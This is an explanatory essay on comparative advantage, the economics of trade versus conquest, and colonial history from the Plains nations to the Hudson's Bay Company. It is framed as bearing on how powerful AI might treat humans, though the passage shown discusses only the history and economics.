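# Trading or taking: what colonial powers chose, and what it suggests about powerful AI

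## What does comparative advantage prove, and what does it leave out?

Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at producing everything. A party has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than its partner would, no matter how many hours the work takes. The English economist David Ricardo published the classic statement of the principle in 1817, and economists still use it to argue for free trade between rich and poor countries.

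The history of European colonisation is hard to reconcile with this principle. Native American peoples traded with English settlers from the seventeenth century on, partly to get manufactured goods that only the settlers could supply. Yet Indigenous nations across the United States have since lost 98.9% of their historical land, according to research by Farrell and colleagues summarised in *Loss of historical lands leaves Indigenous nations in the US more vulnerable* (University of Michigan, 2021). If exchange benefits both sides, why did peoples who traded with colonial powers lose their land? The question also matters for artificial intelligence, because some writers, including an Econlib contributor (2026), expect comparative advantage to preserve a role for people even when machines outdo them at many tasks.

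### Cloth and wine

Ricardo's example comes from *On Foreign Trade*, the seventh chapter of his *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). People in England and Portugal want both cloth and wine, and Ricardo measured the labour each good takes by the number of men who must work for a year to make it. A unit of cloth takes 100 men in England and 90 in Portugal, and a unit of wine takes 120 in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal therefore has an absolute advantage in both goods, meaning it needs less labour to make either.

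Suppose each country wants one unit of each good. Without trade, England uses 220 workers and Portugal 170. If England instead makes two units of cloth and Portugal two units of wine, and they swap one for one, both end up with the same cloth and wine as before and have workers to spare.

| | Makes both goods itself | Specialises and swaps | Workers freed |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 220 | 200 | 20 |
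| Portugal | 170 | 160 | 10 |
| Together | 390 | 360 | 30 |

Portugal gains by buying cloth from England, even though England is worse at weaving, because England gives up less wine to make it. This is a difference in opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of a resource. The 90 Portuguese who could weave a unit of cloth could instead make 90/80, or about 1.13, units of wine, while the 100 English weavers could make only 100/120, or about 0.83. Portugal can therefore put 80 men to work on wine and trade it for cloth that would have taken 90 men at home. England gets wine that would have taken 120 men to make in exchange for cloth that took 100.

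In a footnote to this example, Ricardo described two men who can both make shoes and hats. One is better at both, by a fifth in hats and a third in shoes. Ricardo thought both would benefit if the better man made only shoes and the other made hats.

The two countries could also trade at rates other than one for one. England gains as long as it gives up less than 1.2 units of cloth for a unit of wine, since beyond that it would do better to make its own wine. Portugal gains as long as it gets more than about 0.89 units of cloth for a unit of wine. At a rate of 1.2, Portugal needs about 147 workers instead of 170, and England saves no workers. At 0.89, England needs about 189 workers instead of 220, and Portugal is no better off.

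Both limits come from what each country could do alone, because neither need accept a price that leaves it worse off than it would be without trade. "Gains from trade" likewise means the improvement over having no dealings at all.

### The conditions behind the result

Ricardo assumes that each country keeps its own workers, fields and looms, that either can refuse a bad price and go back to making both goods, and that each survives whatever its labour is worth to the other. He had no reason to dwell on these assumptions when writing about England and Portugal, but a people facing a colonial power could not count on them.

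Ricardo's guarantee that trade leaves neither country worse off depends heavily on each being free to refuse it. *N-S Trade with Weak Institutions* (Anderson 2018) shows this by adding robbery and extortion to a Ricardian model. A rich country, North, trades with a poor one, South, and some of South's workers live by preying on the trade instead of producing. When North moves some of its own workers into patrolling, robbery becomes less rewarding and the robbers return to productive work. South then has more goods to sell and North has fewer, so the price of South's goods falls relative to North's. In the model, this loss usually outweighs what South gains from safer trade, and South can end up worse off than with no trade at all if its government is too weak to organise a withdrawal. The robbers come from the poorer country, so the model does not describe conquest.

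The assumption about survival is easier to miss. The standard theory of markets assumes that everybody could survive without trading, as Coles and Hammond (1993) pointed out in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, following the economist Amartya Sen. If that is true, trade can only add to what people have, so everybody survives with trade too. Coles and Hammond dropped the assumption and worked out what competitive markets would then do.

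Their main example is a farming economy. Suppose that growing a unit of food takes one unit of land and one of labour, and that each person can supply two units of labour and needs one unit of food to live. Of twenty people, ten own three units of land each and the rest own none. The thirty units of land can employ only thirty units of labour, the work of fifteen people. Competition for jobs drives the wage down to subsistence, and five of the landless find no work and starve, even though the harvest is thirty units of food and twenty would have kept everyone alive.

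Nobody in this economy has robbed or cheated anyone. Every market clears, and the outcome is efficient in the economist's sense that no one could gain without somebody else losing. Coles and Hammond found that wherever there is enough food for everyone to survive, sharing out the land would save everyone, and so would paying each person out of an income tax. Food subsidies would not raise the number of survivors. People's safety depends on what they own, and everyone who starves in the version above is landless. A farmer with enough land can turn down a wage that will not feed a family. So a people who lose their land lose both its produce and the fallback that made trade safe for them.

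Ricardo also discussed the condition that capital mostly stays at home. He wrote that English capitalists would do best to move their money to Portugal and make both the cloth and the wine there. They hold back because they feel their capital is insecure outside their immediate control, and because people dislike living under a strange government and new laws. Colonial rule weakens both reasons. Investors who go to a colony find a familiar government and laws, and can put capital directly into the land instead of buying what its inhabitants grow.

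### The option that the model lacks

In Ricardo's model, countries can trade or keep to themselves, but they cannot attack each other. Suppose Portugal sent ships to seize a unit of English cloth instead of paying for it in wine. It would still need 80 workers to make its own wine, but none to make wine for England. It would also need people to build the ships and fight. Whether seizure beats trade depends on how many people that would take, which Ricardo's four numbers don't include. His theorem therefore can't be used to argue for or against seizure.

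Economists who study conflict have complained about this gap for decades. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, Jack Hirshleifer argued that people can make a living by production and exchange or by predation and conflict, and that traditional economics had dealt almost exclusively with the first. He noted that the word "war" does not appear in the index of Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics*, for a long time the standard textbook. Garfinkel and Skaperdas, reviewing later research, attributed the neglect to economists' focus on exchanges that benefit both sides. That focus leaves out places where nobody reliably enforces property rights, as was often the case on colonial frontiers.

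Hirshleifer acknowledged that seizure is wasteful, because exchange increases total wealth while predation only moves it around and destroys some of it in the struggle. But that waste doesn't deter a taker who keeps a large enough part of what remains. Hirshleifer also observed that what a nation can get by diplomacy depends largely on what would happen in a war. This affects the price limits in Ricardo's example. The worst price Portugal will accept is the one at which it would do just as well to weave its own cloth. If England could credibly threaten to burn Portugal's looms, Portugal might accept a worse price, and the sale would still look like trade.

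The principle can operate even without consent. *Comparative Advantage is Not About Trade*, a LessWrong forum post by johnswentworth, imagines a dictator who owns all the industry on a few islands and wants as much construction as possible. The builders need food, so the dictator should assign banana growing to whoever gives up the least construction by doing it. This division of work follows comparative advantage, though nobody trades. The post explains the Atlantic slave trade along the same lines. Land was plentiful in the Americas and workers were few, so labour was worth more there than in Africa, which made it profitable to ship captives across the ocean.

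A commenter objected that the idea loses its point without peaceful exchange. That seems fair as a reading of Ricardo, who was writing about a voluntary bargain, but the logic doesn't depend on peaceful exchange. Comparative advantage determines who should make what to maximize total output. Who keeps the output is a separate question, as johnswentworth said in his replies.

If Ricardo's conditions hold, his argument shows that both countries gain from trade, but not that they gain equally. When cloth and wine trade one for one, England frees twice as many workers as Portugal, and at other rates either country could take nearly the whole gain.

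Comparative advantage also doesn't prove that free trade is the best the stronger side can do, and Ricardo denied that it is in the same book. Adam Smith had argued that European monopolies over colonial trade hurt the mother countries as well as the colonies. In his chapter on colonial trade, Ricardo agreed about the colonies but doubted the claim about the mother countries. He imagined England as a colony of France, paying a subsidy of 10 shillings on every quarter (an old measure) of corn it exported. Corn worth £4 a quarter in England would then sell in France for £3 10s. If the French had been paying £3 15s., they would save 5 shillings a quarter at English expense. Ricardo concluded that a mother country can gain more than it would under perfectly free trade by regulating a colony's trade, while the colony gains less. He still held that free trade was best for the two taken together.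 In his example, France gains through its power over England's laws, without seizing anything outright.

### From free exchange to seizure

Ricardo's subsidy falls between honest trade and plunder. In *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2005), the legal historian Stuart Banner described "a large middle ground between conquest and contract" and argued that sales can be more or less voluntary. A worker who takes a job because the rent is due also acts under constraint. In his account, the constraint on Native American sellers grew stronger as whites gained power and shaped the law to get more sales, of larger tracts, at lower prices.

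The historian Eric Foner, reviewing the book in the *London Review of Books* (2006), accepted much of this but found the account oddly bloodless. In 1794 an American army defeated Indian forces at the Battle of Fallen Timbers, and a treaty then transferred most of Ohio and Indiana to the federal government for a fee. Foner asked whether that was purchase or conquest, and he thought such legal forms should not disguise a conquest. His view is close to the book's, since one can treat consent as a matter of degree and still think a sale made after a lost battle involved very little of it.

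In free exchange, at the near end, either side can refuse and be no worse off than if the other had never come. In a coerced purchase, the buyer still pays, but the threat of what will happen if the owner refuses determines the price. Tribute is a payment that the weaker party makes, often year after year, to be left alone or protected while keeping the land or trade that yields it. Colonial powers could be the weaker party too. Anderson notes that in the seventeenth century the English East India Company paid tribute at the Indian port of Surat because the Mughal emperor was strong there.

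Forced labour is a claim on the person. The Forced Labour Convention of 1930 (United Nations, 1949) defines it as work exacted under threat of a penalty from a person who has not offered it voluntarily. Seizure, at the far end, takes the thing itself, without payment, and needs no continuing relationship. All of these except free exchange count as taking. They are ordered by how much say the owner still has in the transfer, not by how much suffering they cause, since a lifetime of forced labour can be far worse than the loss of a field.

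Colonial powers used every method on this scale, and their choice often depended on what they wanted from a place. In his essay *Colony*, the philosopher James Mill sorted colonies by whether the people or the territory was the main idea. He listed tribute, trade, naval strength and precious metals among the benefits a mother country might seek from territory. His French contemporary Jean-Baptiste Say observed, in a chapter reprinted as *Say on Colonial Slave Labor*, that a nation usually contented itself with a trading post when it dealt with a populous country whose territory it had no hope of possessing.

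In a settler colony, the newcomers want the land itself, to live on and farm. *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (Wolfe, 2006) describes such colonies as working to dissolve the native society and build a new one on the land they have seized. The English in North America fit this description. Foner writes that, unlike the Spanish and the French, they were not chiefly interested in organising the Indians' labour or in trading with them.

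A chartered company was a private trading company licensed by a state, often with the right to make war and govern. The best known was the East India Company, which the historian K. N. Chaudhuri, quoted by Anderson, called "a state within a state" for most of its trading life. It bought Indian goods, mainly with silver, and stored the silver in coastal warehouses for months at a time. Although it had come to trade, it built forts and paid garrisons to protect the warehouses, weighing the expense against the losses it expected from theft and extortion.

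## When does taking pay better than trading?

A power deciding whether to keep trading with a people or to take their land can weigh costs against gains, as the East India Company did with its forts. Taking pays better when

*p* × *V* − *C* − *L* > *T*

*V* is the resource's value when the taker uses it, and *p* is the chance that the attempt succeeds. *C*, the cost of conquest, is everything the taker spends or loses to seize and hold the resource. *L* is the losses from rivals and reputation, such as when a competing power arms the victims or other peoples refuse to deal with a known plunderer. *T* is the value of continued trade, which the taker gives up by attacking.

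Suppose that trade with a people brings in 10 a year, and that their land would bring in 50 a year if taken. At a discount rate of 5%, a permanent income of 10 a year is worth 200 today, because 200 lent at 5% earns 10 a year. The land is likewise worth 1,000. If conquest costs 300 upfront, is certain to succeed and provokes nobody else, taking yields a net 700, compared with 200 from trade. In the table, one number changes at a time.

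| Change to the example | Taking gives | Trade gives | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 − 300 = 700 | 200 | Taking |
| Conquest costs 900 | 1,000 − 900 = 100 | 200 | Trade |
| The land yields 20 a year | 400 − 300 = 100 | 200 | Trade |
| The chance of success is 40% | 400 − 300 = 100 | 200 | Trade |
| The discount rate is 15% | 333 − 300 = 33 | 67 | Trade |

With the other numbers unchanged, trade pays better once conquest costs more than 800. A garrison can push the cost that high even without a major battle. At 30 a year, it adds 600 to the original 300. Trade also pays better if the land would yield less than 25 a year to the taker. That yield depends on replaceability, or how easily the taker can do without the owner's work, knowledge or goods. Farmers who mean to work the land themselves may get the full 50, while a conqueror who can't run the place without its inhabitants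 may get 20. A higher discount rate also favours trade in this example, because the conqueror pays first and collects later.

In this example, both sides gain from trade every year, as Ricardo's principle implies, but the taker still gains more by conquest because it doesn't count the owner's loss. Suppose the land is worth 600 to the people living on it. If they keep it and go on trading, the two sides together have at least 800. After a conquest they have 700, and the taker has all of it. The taker is 500 better off than it would have been by trading.

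### How a threat sets the price

A power that could seize land might still prefer to buy it. In this example, the land is still worth 600 to the owner and 1,000 to the buyer, leaving aside the yearly trade. If neither can use force, they can agree on any price from 600 to 1,000. If the buyer can seize the land at a cost of 300, it will pay at most 300, because above that price seizure is cheaper. The owner will lose the land either way, so any payment is better than none, and the price could even be 50.

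The owner may be right to sign, given the alternative, but is still at least 300 worse off than if the buyer had never come. So the fact that a sale was signed and paid for doesn't prove that the owner sold freely.

The buyer will pay no more for the land than it would cost to conquer it. If better weapons or more settlers bring that cost down to 100, the buyer will offer at most 100. If the owner can resist well enough to raise it to 700, the owner might get 650. A seller under no threat could have accepted that price, but the threat of conquest still limits what the owner can ask. The threat is empty only when conquest would cost more than the 1,000 that the land is worth to the buyer.

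There is some direct evidence of this effect on land prices. In *The elasticity of force*, Wood (1992) developed a theory of negotiation under threat and tested it on treaties between the United States and Native American nations. He concluded that the government used its superior military strength to pay less for Indian land.

### Why anyone fights

If a threat can get the land for 300 or less, it is hard to see why anyone would fight over it. Both sides lose something in a war, so both would do better to agree beforehand on the division the war would produce. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that many standard explanations of war overlook this. They may show that one side, or even both, would gain more from war than it would lose, but that does not explain why the two sides failed to find a bargain that each would have preferred.

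In Fearon's example, two parties are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. Fearon proved that such a range exists whenever the parties can divide the thing in dispute, don't enjoy gambling over it, and recognise that there is one true probability of victory.

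The range of bargains that both sides prefer to war need not include a fair one. Suppose one side has a 95% chance of winning the $100 and would lose only $5 in the fighting, while the other would lose $20. War is then worth $90 to the stronger side and minus $15 to the weaker, so the weaker side would rather hand over the entire $100 than fight. The stronger side gets at least $90 in any peaceful bargain. Both sides still have a reason to avoid war, as Fearon argues, but the weaker side may have to surrender nearly everything to do so.

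Private information is one obstacle to a bargain. If both parties in the $100 example feel sure of winning, each values war at $80 and no split can satisfy them both. They could in principle correct the mistake by comparing what they know, but each has an incentive to exaggerate its strength to get better terms, so neither has much reason to believe the other. Sometimes a party also has to hide its strength to use it. Fearon's example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan over Korea and Manchuria. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own untested army, but explaining its plans to the Russians would have made those plans less likely to work.

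Private information can also lead a weak party to fight a war it expects to lose. Fearon suggests that a small state or group may do this to earn a reputation for being hard to subjugate. In terms of the decision rule, it accepts a heavy loss now so that others will estimate a higher cost of conquest later.

The other obstacle is a commitment problem: a deal both sides would like fails because one of them will later be able to gain by breaking it. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can trust the other's promise. Repeated dealings often help in business, but they don't help here because a gunslinger who trusts the wrong person once may not survive to retaliate.

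The problem is worst when one side is growing stronger. Suppose an established people and a group of newcomers both want a valley that will yield 100 a year for the next ten years, and ignore discounting. In a war, each side loses 20 and the winner keeps the valley. The two sides are equally strong this year, so fighting now is worth 480 to the established people (half of 1,000, minus 20). From next year the newcomers will be certain to win any war, so they will have no reason to concede more than the 20 they would lose by fighting. Even if the newcomers give up the whole of this year's harvest, the established people can count on no more than 120 in all, which is less than the 480 they can expect from fighting now.

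Splitting every harvest equally would give each side 500, more than either can expect from war. The newcomers could sincerely promise to do this, but nothing will hold them to it next year, so the established people have reason to fight while they still have an even chance. Fearon argues that preventive war happens because the rising side can't bind itself to a deal, not only because power is shifting. He thought preventive motives were common, and quoted the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the Great Powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

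Fearon treats each side as if it were a single person. He sets aside cases where leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the burden, though he considers them very important in practice. The decision rule has the same limitation. A governor or a company may gain more by taking even when the country behind it, which sends the troops, would have done better to trade.

### When the buyer's bill keeps growing

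So far the value of trade has been fixed at 10 a year. In practice it changes, and trade itself can change it. *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2011) models a country that owns a finite resource, such as oil, and sells it to a country that has none. Extraction costs nothing. In every period the buyer can also arm and invade. An invasion captures part of the remaining stock and destroys the rest, and the buyer captures more if it has armed more heavily. Neither country can commit to a future policy.

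Whether taking is better than trading depends on how buyers respond to scarcity. Demand for oil is inelastic, meaning that when the price rises by 1%, purchases fall by less than 1%. As the stock runs down, the price therefore rises faster than sales shrink, and the buyer's total bill grows. If an invasion would capture all the remaining oil, the buyer could keep consuming exactly as before without paying, so its gain from war is the entire future bill minus the cost of arms. Since the bill grows without limit, it eventually exceeds the cost of arms, however high that is.

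War comes sooner if many small firms own the resource. Firms that expect an invasion in the tenth year will sell everything before then, because they would lose whatever remained. The buyer expects this and attacks earlier, while there is still something to take, so the firms sell out earlier still. Repeating this reasoning moves the war back to the first year. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the "unraveling of peace". It happens even if the war would be a catastrophe for the seller's people, since no firm can prevent the war by holding back its own sales. A limit on how fast firms can extract the resource can delay the war, but they extract at full capacity until it arrives.

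The result holds only if demand is inelastic and an invader can capture enough of the stock. If demand is elastic, the buyer's total spending on the resource falls as it runs out, and a buyer that prefers peace in one year will prefer it in every later year.

The seller's government can prevent some of these wars by taking control of sales and slowing them, which keeps the stock from running low and weakens the buyer's motive to attack. But the government can't credibly promise good terms for the future, so the buyer arms every year to secure them, and the seller in effect compensates the buyer for those arms through concessions. If these concessions would leave the seller worse off than a war, the two countries fight, in some cases where unregulated trade would have kept the peace.

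Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the model with the War of the Pacific, which Chile fought against Bolivia and Peru from 1879 to 1884. Chile and Bolivia had long disagreed about their border in the Atacama Desert without fighting over it. Then guano and nitrates from the region became valuable as fertiliser, and British farmers were reluctant to switch to substitutes when prices rose. An 1866 treaty divided the guano proceeds equally between Chile and Bolivia, and an 1872 agreement provided for joint regulation of the industry. These arrangements failed. Chile won the war, and its national revenue rose from 15 million pesos in 1880 to 60 million in 1890. The case fits the model only loosely, because Chile wanted the nitrates for revenue, whereas the invader in the model wants to use the resource itself.

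The assumption of costless extraction also matters for colonial cases. It makes the owners perfectly replaceable, because the invader can keep using the resource without anyone's labour or skill. An invader who needed the owners to dig or farm would have to feed and guard them, so taking would save less than the full amount it would have paid them in trade.

### Trade when land is in dispute

When land is disputed, trade can also leave two rivals worse off, even if they never go to war. *Trade and insecure resources* (Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2015) models two small neighbouring countries. Each has workers and land that nobody can take from it. They also dispute a further tract of land, and each one's share depends on how heavily it has armed relative to the other. Both can trade with the rest of the world at prices they cannot influence.

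Suppose both countries export a crop that uses a lot of land. Opening up to trade raises the price of the crop, and with it the value of land relative to labour. The disputed tract is then worth more relative to the wages of the people needed to fight for it, so both countries arm more. If they are identical, each still gets half the tract, and they gain nothing from the extra arms. When the world price is only slightly above the price at home, this waste outweighs the gains from trade, and both countries would be better off not trading. At much higher world prices, trade is worthwhile.

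This trap can be hard to escape because, over part of the price range, each country does better by trading no matter what its rival does, although both would gain if both stopped. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The result reverses if the countries import the land-intensive crop. Land then loses value relative to labour, so they arm less and also enjoy the ordinary gains from trade.

In *Trade in the Shadow of Power* (Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2011), an earlier model by the same economists, England makes cloth, Spain makes wine, and both can divert resources into guns to seize each other's goods. A country that makes more guns gets better terms, because it takes a larger share of both goods and its own product becomes scarcer. The country whose product people value more is richer when property is secure. But with no security at all and equal resources, it ends up with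 the smaller share, because the output it loses for each worker it moves into making guns is worth more.

A comparative advantage in something valuable can become a handicap when the other side can take it. Suppose people spend three quarters of their income on cloth. Solving the model's equations for this case gives England 75% of all the cloth and wine if property is secure. If no property is secure and each country's share of the goods equals its share of the guns, England gets only about 41%. It then puts about 44% of its resources into guns, while Spain puts in about 62%.

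These results don't mean that trade generally makes rivals more aggressive, because the rivals in the 2015 model sell to outsiders. Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Yotov (2020) found in *Arming in the global economy* that adversaries who trade with each other have less incentive to arm, for any given level of arms on the other side, because arming affects the terms on which they trade. The effect of trade therefore depends on whom a country trades with as well as how much. Chartered companies assumed that commerce needed force. One governor-general of the Dutch East India Company told his directors that "we cannot make war without trade nor trade without war".

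### Raiding and trading on the Great Plains

Native American nations also faced this choice in dealing with one another. Benson (2006), in *Intertribal Conflict on the Great Plains*, examined relations among the Plains nations before the United States confined them to reservations. He argued against writers who described Plains warfare as a contest for prestige in which nobody fought for land. He used an economic model from *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994), a study of relations between Native Americans and whites. In this model, groups negotiate when that is worth more to them jointly than fighting, and a side with more to gain from peace may pay the other tribute.

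People on the Plains fought wars for land before Europeans arrived. At Crow Creek, in what is now South Dakota, archaeologists found the remains of at least 486 people from a farming village that attackers wiped out around 1325. Europeans changed how much each side risked by fighting, because the horses and guns they brought reached some nations well before others.

The Apache were among the first on the southern Plains to have horses. In the seventeenth century they rode in leather armour against people on foot and took over a huge area, where they hunted buffalo for part of the year and farmed in the river valleys from spring to August. This way of life may well have given them a better diet than the Comanche had, but the farming made them easy to attack. The Comanche also had horses but stayed on the move all year, which made them hard to punish. Their riders attacked the scattered family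 farms one at a time, and when the Apache gathered a force to strike back, they usually couldn't find anyone to fight. By about 1725 the Comanche had driven the Apache from the northern part of this territory.

The Teton Sioux became strong enough to dominate the Arikara, a farming people, but did not drive them out because they wanted Arikara corn and had no wish to grow it themselves. They let the Arikara keep farming and trade horses and crops for guns and kettles, then settled at the Arikara villages in winter and took the profits. Tribute brought in something every year, whereas a raid would have brought in one harvest. The Sioux had what the economist Mancur Olson called an encompassing interest, a stake in their subjects' future output that limits how much is worth taking now.

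The same nation could trade with one neighbour while raiding another. The Shoshoni, who dominated the northern Plains from about 1735 to 1765, raided widely for captives and exchanged them in the south for horses and metal. They stayed on fairly good terms with the Crow, whose trading partners on the Missouri River could supply farm produce and European goods. Once a nation had secured one such connection, it had less to gain from peace with anyone else.

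Five northern peoples, among them the Blackfeet and the Cree, formed a loose coalition against the Shoshoni. They got guns from fur traders, while the Shoshoni could get them only secondhand, and from about 1770 they pushed the Shoshoni back. The Blackfeet captured most of the horses and prisoners. As the Blackfeet grew stronger than their partners and the Shoshoni threat faded, raiding those partners became more attractive than cooperating with them, and the coalition split into hostile camps.

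Lasting agreements were also difficult because a Plains chief could persuade warriors but not command them, so he couldn't guarantee that his own people would respect a boundary or leave a neighbour's horses alone. He might want to keep a deal and be unable to, whereas in the commitment problem of a rising power, the leaders themselves will want to break it.

Benson relies on the accounts of traders and historians and mostly infers the value of raiding and trading from what people did, so his cases illustrate the decision rule better than they test it. But in these cases the same people switched between raiding and trading as the effort and losses involved changed. This makes it hard to argue that Plains nations fought only for honour, or that one nation was warlike by nature and another peaceful.

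Holding land was harder than winning it. The seven Teton Sioux tribes, one of the largest groups on the Plains, had about 16,000 people and 4,000 fighting men, too few to occupy or even patrol the hunting grounds they claimed. Hunters entered the contested zones between rival nations only with great caution, so buffalo flourished there while the herds in safer territory dwindled. That scarcity made the contested zones more tempting and led to new invasions. The fighting over an area ended only when too few buffalo remained to be worth fighting for.

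## When did colonial powers find trade worth more than land?

The Teton Sioux let the Arikara stay because they wanted corn and had no wish to grow it. Likewise, European powers often judged the people of a place by what they wanted from the place. If they wanted goods that only the inhabitants could supply, they had reason to leave them on their land and keep buying. If they wanted labour, they had reason to keep people nearby, but not to let them refuse the work. From 1573, for example, the Spanish made Andean communities send a seventh of their men to the silver and mercury mines. If settlers wanted land to farm, the inhabitants were in the way.

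A fur buyer relied on hunters he could not easily replace, but a settler could grow wheat without the people who had owned the field.

### Land or labour

Wolfe built his theory of settler colonialism on this difference. Colonists who live off other people's work need those people to stay, but in his view settlers need them gone. He called this need a "logic of elimination" and distinguished it from genocide. It has sometimes led to mass killing, but a government can also eliminate a native society by moving people away, dividing common land into private plots, or bringing up children to forget where they came from.

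Wolfe draws part of his evidence from how white Americans classified people by race. They came to count anyone with any African ancestry as black, which enlarged a population whose labour they exploited. They tended to treat the children of mixed Native families as less Indian with each generation, which reduced the number of people who could claim land. Wolfe also wrote that "invasion is a structure not an event", meaning the pressure continues after the conquest because the settlers stay.

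One objection is that settlers often wanted labour too, and Schayegh (2024) collects many such cases in *Settler colonial studies*. Jewish owners of large farms in Palestine employed tens of thousands of Palestinians, who cost less than Jewish workers, and labour Zionists criticised them for it. In Kenya, some African leaders forced their own people to work for the British settler state. Schayegh also objects that the theory covers only the settler colonies that succeeded. French Algeria hardly figures in it, despite a very large settler population, because the settlers never became a majority and eventually lost the country.

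Colonisers who depended on native labour could also kill on an enormous scale. King Leopold II of Belgium owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908, and his managers used horrific violence to make people work. Hundreds of thousands died, perhaps millions. Schayegh concludes that exploitation and elimination are overlapping forms of a single approach, in which colonisers treated native people's bodies as dispensable.

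The Congo seriously undermines any claim that being useful keeps people safe. Colonisers can value labour yet have little reason to protect the workers they have if they can seize more from the next village. Still, Wolfe's distinction explains, as Schayegh's single approach does not, why Leopold's agents took hostages to make villagers gather rubber, while settlers who wanted a valley were glad to see its people leave. The distinction is better for describing what colonisers wanted at a given time and place than for classifying whole colonies.

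In a later essay, *The Settler Complex*, Wolfe acknowledged that settlers depend on other people's work. Some of that work is done before they arrive. Settlers in Palestine, for example, acquired crops, orchards and whole cities. People who clear and plant their land make it more valuable both to themselves and to anyone who might take it.

### How many people were there

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson linked the kind of colony Europeans founded to how many people already lived there. In *Reversal of Fortune* (2002), they compared former European colonies using two rough measures of prosperity in 1500, the share of people living in towns and population density. The places that were more prosperous then are generally poorer now. A town-dwelling share ten percentage points lower in 1500 is associated with roughly twice the income per person today.

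They explain this by what Europeans could gain in each place. A dense population could supply forced labour and taxes, and in Mexico and Peru the Spanish could take over existing systems of tribute. Colonisers there set up institutions to extract wealth from the majority and had little reason to protect that majority's property. Thinly populated places had fewer people to tax or put to work, and more room for Europeans to settle. The settlers demanded secure property rights for themselves, which helped their descendants grow rich once industry arrived.

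The study is mainly about modern incomes, so it gives only indirect evidence of what colonisers were thinking. The term "thinly populated" can also mislead, because epidemics emptied many places after Europeans arrived. The "good" institutions of the settler colonies protected the settlers' property, often on land that had belonged to the people already living there, for whom a low population density was a danger.

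Population density can't be the whole explanation, though. The country around Hudson Bay was among the most sparsely populated in the Americas, yet for two centuries few Europeans tried to settle it. Europeans came for furs, and the climate near the bay made farming unattractive.

### The Hudson's Bay Company

Charles II chartered the Hudson's Bay Company in 1670. He gave it the sole right among English subjects to trade in the lands whose rivers drain into Hudson Bay, and declared it the owner of those lands, called Rupert's Land. They covered an area more than a third the size of present-day Canada, but the company occupied only a handful of posts along the shore. Its men waited there for Cree and Assiniboine traders to bring furs down the rivers by canoe. The company built no major inland post until Cumberland House in 1774.

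The most important fur was beaver, which European hatters made into felt. Beavers live scattered along streams and ponds, and their fur is best in winter. Collecting many pelts took thousands of people who knew the country and could feed themselves through the winter and carry the pelts hundreds of miles. The company had at most a few hundred employees for most of its first century. It also bought "coat beaver", pelts that hatters prized because Indigenous people had worn them as robes until the long outer hairs rubbed off and left the soft wool beneath.

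Driving these people off would therefore have gained the company little besides a large area of forest. It would have had to replace the Cree with men sent from Britain, who were much worse at the work.

Trade didn't make the company rich straight away, and the worst threat to its profits came from other Europeans. The company paid a dividend of 50% in 1684, but the French captured several of its posts, and shareholders received nothing between 1690 and 1718. After that it paid fairly regular dividends for decades.

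The economists Ann Carlos and Frank Lewis used the company's account books to study its dealings with hunters, most fully in *Commerce by a Frozen Sea* (2010). Both sides counted prices in "made beaver", the value of one good beaver pelt. Directors in London set an official rate for every item, from a kettle to a gun, and for every other kind of fur. The men at the posts usually charged more. A manager might ask four pelts for something London had priced at three. He used part of the margin for the gifts that opened each season's trade. How much he could charge depended on who else was buying furs.

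Carlos and Lewis found that hunters got better prices where French traders could reach them. When French competition grew in the 1730s, the company paid more at York Factory and Fort Albany, two of its main posts. This fits Ricardo's price limits, since a hunter with a second buyer can refuse a worse offer from the first. But higher prices also encouraged people to trap more, and Carlos and Lewis estimate that the beaver population around these posts fell. Hunters kept the land, but the trade made it less productive for them.

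In 1821 the Hudson's Bay Company merged with its rival, the North West Company of Montreal. It could then pay less for furs, and in some districts it limited trapping to let the beaver recover. Even with this power over prices, it had no reason to drive hunters out of the forests.

By the 1850s, politicians in Canada wanted the prairies in the south of Rupert's Land for farms, and in 1857 a committee of the British Parliament looked into the Hudson's Bay Company's rights. Sir George Simpson, who ran the company's business in North America, told the committee that the country was not suited to settlement. Members then read him a passage from his own travel book, in which he had imagined steamboats and populous towns on the Rainy River. The committee proposed that Canada take over the districts fit for settlement and that the company keep its monopoly elsewhere, in effect dividing the territory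 by what outsiders wanted from each part.

The company's owners soon changed their minds too. In 1863 a group of London financiers bought control and promoted the business to investors partly as a land company. The company surrendered Rupert's Land to the Crown under a deed signed in November 1869, and the Crown transferred the territory to Canada in July 1870. The company received £300,000 and kept its trading posts, some land around them, and a claim to one-twentieth of the "fertile belt", the good farmland between Lake Winnipeg and the Rocky Mountains. That share came to about seven million acres. Its value depended on farmers arriving, so the company, which had once needed hunters to stay on the land, now stood to gain from settlement.

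Nobody had asked the people who lived there. The Métis of the Red River, a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent, set up their own government in 1869 and forced Canada to negotiate over the creation of Manitoba. Starting in 1871, Canada made a series of treaties with the First Nations of the prairies. At the talks at Qu'Appelle in 1874, a Saulteaux chief named Pasqua pointed to a company official and brought up the £300,000. "We want that money," he said, according to the record published by Alexander Morris, who negotiated for the Crown.

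The same company operated in the prairies and the northern forest under the same charter, which makes the contrast between them unusually informative. Demand for beaver had weakened as silk hats became fashionable, and railways were expected to make prairie wheat worth growing. But a railway could not turn the northern forest into farmland, and the fur trade carried on there for generations.

### Mutual need around the Great Lakes

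Around the Great Lakes, the French needed both furs and allies from Indigenous nations, first against the Iroquois and then against the British. They had far too few soldiers to command these nations. The historian Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991) describes the shared customs that developed there between the French and Algonquian-speaking peoples. White later set out the conditions that made this possible: power was roughly balanced, each side wanted something the other had, and neither could gather enough force to make the other do as it wished.

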